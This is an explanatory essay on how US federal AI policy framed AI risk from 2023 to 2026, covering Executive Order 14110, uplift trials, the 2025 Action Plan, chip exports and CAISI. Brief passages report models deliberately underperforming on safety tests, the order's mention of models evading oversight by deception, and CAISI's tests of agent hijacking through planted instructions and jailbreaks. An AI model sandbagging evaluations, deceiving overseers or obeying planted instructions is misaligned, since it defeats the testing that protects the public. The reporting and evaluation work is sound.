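# How US federal AI policy has described AI risk, 2023–2026: misuse, national security and competition with China

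## The misuse argument in Executive Order 14110

Between 2023 and 2026, the US federal government changed its view of what makes advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous, along with its policies. This kind of view, called a risk frame, covers what the danger is, who causes it and what government should do about it. Four risk frames competed in Washington.

- Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm, such as making a pathogen or attacking a network.
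- Loss of control is an AI system acting against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. Nobody has to intend the harm.
- Social harms include bias, fraud and disinformation. Fraud is deliberate and so overlaps with misuse, but officials who stress social harms usually look to civil rights and consumer law, while officials who stress misuse look to weapons and national security.
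- The race argument places the danger abroad. It holds that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and should therefore avoid rules that slow its developers.

Presidents of both parties acted on these frames mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order needs no vote in Congress, but it can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already grants. It can require a department to write guidance, attach conditions to research grants or use an information-gathering power that Congress granted decades ago. It cannot appropriate money or create a crime, and a licensing system for AI models would need a statute. The next president can revoke an order on the first day in office.

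President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 within those limits on 30 October 2023.

### The argument by premise

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opened by warning of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Its rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, rested on a narrower argument about misuse. The provisions imply four premises for this argument, though Biden's officials did not publish it in numbered form.

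1. Capable models give attackers real uplift. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine.
2. The resulting harm could be very large.
3. Government can identify the dangerous models before their release.
4. Developers will not report enough about these models unless the law requires it.

If all four claims hold, government has reason to make developers report on their most powerful models early. Few people dispute that an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid could do enormous damage. Officials acted on thin evidence that models help attackers because even a small rise in the chance of a mass-casualty attack justifies some paperwork. Researchers have since run controlled trials to test whether models do help. Early identification depends on finding an inexpensive measurement that tracks dangerous ability. The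 claim about reporting rests on incentives, since a developer pays for the tests and suffers the bad publicity, while the public bears most of the harm from a danger that nobody looked for.

### What the order required

The central term was "dual-use foundation model". It covered a model with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that generally learned without human labels and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify until it did. Safeguards did not take a model outside the definition. The White House gave three examples of dangerous tasks:

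- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets;
- escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what the model is doing.

The weapons and cyber examples concern misuse. The last example concerns loss of control, which the order included in the same legal definition but did not give separate rules.

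Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct parts of industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. Companies had to describe their training plans and the security around them, and state who held the model weights (the parameters that in effect are the model) and how the holders protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and any measures taken in response.

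The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The reporting duty did not give Commerce any power to delay or block a release.

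Officials also needed to identify the relevant models before anyone had tested them, and they chose computing power as the criterion. Until the Commerce Department could write a better rule, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

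A common rule of thumb shows where real models would fall:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split training data into tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards.

- A general model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. It falls below its threshold of 10^26.
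- A biological model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations. It exceeds its threshold of 10^23.

The biological model needs 750 times less computing than the general model, yet only the biological model's developer has to report. The general model would reach its own reporting threshold if it were trained on about 33.4 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. The interim threshold could also cover a biological model that the definition left out, because 10 billion parameters arguably falls short of "tens of billions".

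The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their theoretical maximum speed.

Other provisions were meant to give the government some expertise of its own. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI could be misused to create CBRN threats and recommend rules to the president. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The order also called for a framework for nucleic acid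 synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on orders and customers.

Much of the testing work went to the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's order did not name. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. It had no power to compel tests and relied on agreements with companies.

### The evidence on uplift

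The experimental evidence was very thin when Biden signed the order. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early classroom exercise, run without a control group, in which chatbots gave non-scientists sensitive biological information. Two better-designed studies followed in early 2024. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a large language model (LLM) as well, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Both studies used models from 2023 and assessed only written work.

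The largest laboratory trial also did not find the predicted effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

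That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Model users did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis added afterwards estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but it cannot exclude a moderate one.

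Results were very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Of the 57 participants, ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between the two conditions, while 47 had technical backgrounds and stayed in one. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, perhaps because every participant received the key scientific paper at the start.

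The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found a gain of similar size in written laboratory instructions. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Together, these results most likely mean that models were giving novices knowledge much faster than practical laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive.

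Better answers to biology questions do not necessarily lead to better attack plans. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group used only internet search, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Expert graders did not know which plans had model help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, even though graders judged that 19% of the model-assisted biological plans contained expert-level instruction.

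The order's weapons clause concerned non-experts, and most trials have also tested non-experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that trained people may gain more, since they ask more precise questions and can spot bad answers. Anthropic reported a trial with trained people in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Nobody produced a complete protocol, but the twelve participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, against 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than an internet-only group, though that group had just six members.

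The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer, smaller trial that compared ten novices using a model called Beam with ten using the Chinese model Kimi K3. It reports no significant difference between the groups and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial adds little because it had no group without a model, and so cannot show how either model compares with a search engine.

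The evidence on cybersecurity changed within a month. RAND ran a randomised trial for the British institute between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that AI produced mostly insignificant gains in completing a whole attack. Novices with AI did 18 percentage points better on the easiest attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. Then Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the operator needed no knowledge of hacking. The targets were passive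 and undefended. Even so, the earlier trial had measured how much a chatbot helps a person, so it missed most of what mattered once a model could carry out the attacks alone.

This evidence suggests that the order's premise of uplift, that AI models would help people carry out attacks, was still a forecast in 2023. It has since come true for simulated cyberattacks. In biology, it holds for knowledge and planning tasks, but no published trial has shown novices completing dangerous laboratory work because of a model.

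### Objections and replies

Critics of the thresholds argued that compute is a poor proxy for danger. The order defined a dangerous model by what it could do, but applied the reporting duty based on the number of operations used to train it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and they can improve a finished model by adding software tools around it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 such additions raised success on a standard programming test by almost 40%. A fixed threshold therefore lets more dangerous models through each year, and can also burden developers of large models that have no special ability in biology or hacking.

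Defenders answered that compute was only a filter, and that closer testing could then separate the harmless models from the others. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, the number is hard to dispute, and a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. Biden had also told Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the tests being reliable. Testing worked when Gupta and colleagues found the radiological problem before release. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and a repeat of the test showed the model was back under the thresholds. But the British institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, so test results can also mislead.

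A second complaint was that officials were regulating a danger nobody had demonstrated. That was fair in 2023, but the order asked for information, and thin evidence is a reason to ask for more. It is harder to say whether companies would have supplied it anyway. In July 2025, after the order had been revoked, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, which had groups of eight to ten people. That count leaves out the GPT-4 trial OpenAI had published the year before. By 2026 Amazon and Anthropic were publishing trials with no federal duty to do so, which is evidence against the strongest form of the fourth premise. Each company still chose its own participants, comparison group and passing mark. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report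 uplift, although their own results were mostly null.

The legal objection was that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies, into standing oversight of commercial software. The act's text partly supported the administration. It lets the president demand reports and records needed to administer the act, and Commerce had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. The order accordingly tied the reporting requirement to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and critical infrastructure. Still, requiring companies to report continuously on unfinished products went further than a one-off survey of steelmakers. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

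### Revocation

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy.

By then agencies had carried out much of the preparatory work. By January 2024, Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from leading developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. NIST had published guidance on generative AI and draft guidance on misuse, Homeland Security had delivered its CBRN assessment, and the White House science office had issued the DNA screening framework. The AI Safety Institute had signed testing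 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and, with its British counterpart, had examined a model from each company before release.

Revoking the order removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty, along with the provisions on bias and disinformation. It did not cancel the institute's voluntary agreements with the two companies. The institute stayed open and was later renamed.

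## The race argument in the 2025 AI Action Plan

Biden's officials had already made rivalry with China part of AI policy when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about whether safety work helps a country lead or holds it back.

### China policy under Biden

On 7 October 2022, a year before Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, with a presumption that applications would be denied. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips. Because the United States and its allies dominated both chip design and chipmaking equipment, officials could slow a rival without controlling ideas or software.

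The 2022 rule covered chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon sold China versions with slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on a score for raw calculating power:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

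A chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its score was 296 × 8 = 2,368, so Nvidia could keep selling to China without a licence.

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented competition and safety as compatible. It warned that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and that losing the technological edge would damage American security and weaken human rights abroad. It made attracting skilled immigrants a national security priority and told intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain. It also put the AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, and said such testing would be essential to preserving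 American leadership.

The Biden administration also talked with China about AI risks. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### From safe leadership to dominance

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The order's statement of policy did not mention safety, whereas the first principle on Biden's list had been that AI must be safe and secure.

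Vice President JD Vance delivered this message at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He argued that heavy regulation would protect large companies from competitors and could cripple a young industry, and he warned other governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

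The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July. It opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this with the space race. The signatories were Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and his national security adviser Marco Rubio. They recommended more than 90 federal actions under three pillars:

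- innovation, which includes removing regulation, supporting openly available models and speeding up the use of AI in business and government;
- infrastructure, mainly data centres, chip factories and electricity;
- diplomacy and security, which includes exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on chips.

The introduction refers to competitors without naming China. Later sections do name it, and one directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

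The Action Plan still addresses safety, but less prominently. Its introduction sets out principles for all three pillars and puts protection against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks last, after the interests of American workers and freedom from ideological bias. The plan ends with sections on testing models for national security risks and on biosecurity.

The reasoning behind this order has four premises: a country that leads in AI gains a decisive economic and military advantage, China is close enough to take the lead, domestic rules slow American developers, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of moving fast. The conclusion is that the United States should avoid rules that slow its developers. Trump's officials did not set out these premises one by one, but the conclusion needs all four.

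### What a lead is worth

The White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Supporters can also argue that a lead may compound, because developers use today's models to build the next ones. Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a military benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, noted in May that models including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A country that has such a model months before its rival can repair its own systems first and attack its rival's.

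*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives a historical reason to doubt the race argument. Ding argued that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, favour the countries that spread them most widely through their economies, which need not be the countries that invent them. AI development also has no finish line, unlike the race to land on the moon. Trump's officials accepted part of this criticism, writing in the plan that slow adoption may hold the country back more than any shortage of models.

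The best answer from supporters of the race argument is that some advantages require a lead of only a few months. For example, an unknown software flaw is valuable until somebody fixes it. This is convincing for cyberattacks, but it gives little support to the idea that whoever has the best model at a given moment will gain lasting economic dominance.

### How close China is

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, on a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks and estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average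 of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies built every model at the frontier in that period.

These figures support the claim that China is close, but they do not show that moving faster widens the US lead. American developers were already moving quickly under very few federal rules, and the gap remained a matter of months. In September 2026, however, Trump said that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). If he is right, the United States has some time for testing.

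Supporters reasonably reply that a lead lasts only while the leader keeps up its pace. The argument then depends on how much a particular rule would slow developers, and the White House gave no estimate of this in the plan's passage on regulation.

### How much rules slow developers

By a rough calculation, a rule that slows American AI progress would eventually reduce the lead over China much more than one that delays each release by a fixed time. Suppose the lead is seven months, or about 30 weeks, and China's pace does not change. Testing that delays each release by three weeks would shorten the lead by a tenth, and the loss would not grow with each model if the developer can train the next one during the test. A rule that makes American progress 10% slower would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in just under six years.

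The best case for deregulation is that many small duties can together delay a release, especially at companies without large legal departments. Biden's order was a weak example of this, since officials could not use it to delay a release. The White House complained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a prediction about later rules.

Trump's officials also described obstacles that lighter rules on AI models would not remove. The official web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid. In the full plan, officials blamed slow adoption partly on complex regulation, but also on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Some safety standards might therefore speed adoption. Permits for power lines are regulations too, and the plan would streamline them, but a developer can get a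 faster permit without being excused from testing its models.

### Which danger is worse

The race argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the same dangerous abilities will still arrive some months later, under an authoritarian government. American caution would then have added very little safety, and the United States would have given up influence over how the world uses the technology. The argument is serious, and people can accept it without thinking that AI is harmless.

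It does require a comparison. Going faster is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm from that lead > rise in the chance of an AI catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe

If a Chinese lead in AI would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe, racing is worth the added risk only if each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk reduces the chance of a Chinese lead by more than two points. Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities or harms, and Trump's officials did not offer any.

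Critics add that the two dangers are connected. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. Racing may also lead both countries to test less. Supporters are right that the US might achieve little by slowing down alone, but that is also a reason to seek limits that bind both countries. Their point favours unrestricted speed only if China would reject or break such limits.

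### The order against state AI laws

The Action Plan took a fairly mild position on state laws. It proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. In July 2025, shortly before the plan was released, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, from a budget bill.

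On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. He wrote that the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy, and that its companies could win only if they were free from cumbersome regulation. He told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

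The case for one national standard is reasonable, because developers sell the same model in every state and the strictest state can in effect write the rules for the whole country. But the law Trump singled out, from Colorado, concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It mostly affects businesses that use AI to make those decisions and has little bearing on how fast a frontier developer trains its next model, so competition with China is a poor reason for attacking it. The order also could not cancel any state law by itself, since that takes a court or Congress. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models later the same month.

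### Selling chips to China

If a narrow lead matters this much, the United States should be reluctant to sell China the hardware it lacks. The White House seemed to agree in the Action Plan, where it called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. It proposed checking the location of chips to catch smuggling, and new controls on parts for chip-making machines. Trump's decisions on Nvidia went back and forth:

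- In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales.
- On 14 July 2025, nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.
- In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.
- On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.
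- On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000. It required testing in the United States and limited sales to China to half of a product's American sales.

The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and scores 15,832. That is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the score of the H20.

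Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off the Chinese market. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, which lends this argument some support because it suggests that the regulators also worried about dependence.

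Critics replied that China will pay for Huawei's development whatever Nvidia does, and that Chinese companies need computing power now. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

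The critics have the better argument if the premises about the race are true. More chips help Chinese developers immediately, while Chinese dependence on Nvidia is an uncertain benefit to the US that Beijing is trying to prevent. Trump was also inconsistent about how secure the US lead is. He announced the H200 decision, which allowed a large sale of chips, three days before he signed the order against state laws on the grounds that rules like Colorado's would endanger the lead.

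### Copying American models

Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions that by May Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

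It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. If much of it does, moving faster protects the American lead less than the race argument assumes. If Chinese developers could reproduce any American model six months after its release, for example, the lead would stay at six months however fast American developers moved. Faster progress would still widen the gap in capability during those six months, which could matter in a conflict, but Chinese companies would also have models capable of serious harm sooner. To lengthen the delay, American companies would have to screen customers, limit access to their best models or release them later. Each of these measures slows the spread of American AI, so a government worried about distillation has a reason to want some of the restrictions that the race argument opposes.

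### Talks with China

The Trump administration opened talks with China out of concern about misuse. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would work on keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The two rivals can share this interest because a criminal group with a powerful hacking model threatens banks in both countries. The Chinese government described the aim more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

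Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

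Trump quickly limited what the talks might lead to. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported another refusal on 2 October, along with a voluntary safety accord among the leaders of six American technology companies.

Countries can race each other and still keep a channel for discussing incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Joint safety research is riskier because it could show a rival how American models work and where they fail. But officials can share some information, such as methods for preventing model theft or warnings about a criminal group, without revealing how to build a better model, so Trump's objection to opening up to a competitor does not apply to it.

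Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the administration and its allies were almost alone in wanting to accelerate AI without government ground rules, and that even Xi took a different view. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in China, published a commentary that similarly described the two countries as beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Neither source shows that Beijing would accept limits that outsiders could check. The country that is behind also has an obvious interest in persuading the other to slow down.

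The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control of AI. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would cover far more than the nuclear decisions Biden and Xi discussed in 2024. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The word "involved" applies both to a commander who approves a list of targets drawn up by an AI system and to one who chooses every target personally.

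## Safety arguments that survived as national security

Trump revoked Biden's order, but his officials kept using several of its warnings about dangerous models as national security arguments. They still warned about capabilities such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. They named an outside enemy who would use those capabilities, relied on security agencies to respond and avoided imposing binding duties on developers.

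The national security version keeps the 2023 misuse argument's premises about uplift, the scale of the harm and early identification, but drops the claim that developers will not report enough unless the law requires it. Biden's officials worried about any non-expert who might make a weapon, while Trump's officials usually speak of foreign adversaries and criminals as the likely attackers.

In the race argument, a Chinese lead is the main danger and American rules are a cause of it. Officials who argue from national security also want to beat China, but they accept that an American model can be dangerous too, so they have a reason to examine it before release.

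### Nucleic acid synthesis screening

An attacker needs materials as well as a model's advice to build a virus. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA and RNA from outside suppliers, so screening those orders can stop an attack that a model helped to plan, without requiring anything of AI developers.

Federal guidance on screening dates from 2010 and was at first a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order tied it to research money. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the terms on 29 April 2024 in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024):

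- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that follow the framework.
- Suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check that the customer has a legitimate use for it, keep records and report suspicious orders.
- Makers of benchtop machines should build sequence screening into them.

At first, suppliers had to check orders for dangerous sequences 200 nucleotides long, nucleotides being the "letters" of genetic code. That length was due to drop to 50 on 13 October 2026, which would make it harder to hide a pathogen by ordering it in small pieces. The list of sequences to check for was also due to grow beyond those of regulated pathogens and toxins.

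The purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It was mainly about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and it ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern" such as China. It also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and called for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the call for legislation in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), and wanted Congress to extend screening to buyers without federal funding, whom the framework does not cover.

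The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the commitment under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity". It proposed that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' own declarations. It also proposed that suppliers share data on suspicious customers, since a buyer rejected by one company can try another.

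OSTP's 90 days ran out on 3 August 2025. Legis1, a service that covers Congress, reported that the framework had still not changed by July 2026, citing the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, tells researchers in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that it will update its guidance "once the new framework is available". The stricter 50-nucleotide standard therefore belonged to a framework that Trump had ordered officials to rewrite 17 months earlier, and it is unclear whether any supplier had to meet it.

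Few people in Washington argue against gene synthesis screening in principle. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for a mandatory system in an open letter, published by GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reversed the usual competition argument in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, arguing that suppliers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market, which would benefit American companies that already screen. This works if the rule binds buyers, because cheap foreign suppliers must then screen as well. Screening kept its political support, but a missed deadline delayed it by more than a year.

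### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Model testing fared better. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Yet national security became the main reason for the centre's work. The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. According to its NIST page, its remit still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Commerce added the job of examining rival countries' models for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and foreign influence. The centre must also resist "burdensome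 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

In the Action Plan, officials put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Its best-known early evaluation, from September 2025, concerned China. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured ability, and the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Others measured security:

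- In simulated hijackings, testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on American frontier models.
- With a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
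- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result is a useful warning to any business choosing an agent. The refusal figures matter less for stopping attackers, who can download DeepSeek's models and retrain them to comply. The count of party narratives is evidence about political influence, which is largely separate from the weapons and hacking risks in Biden's definition.

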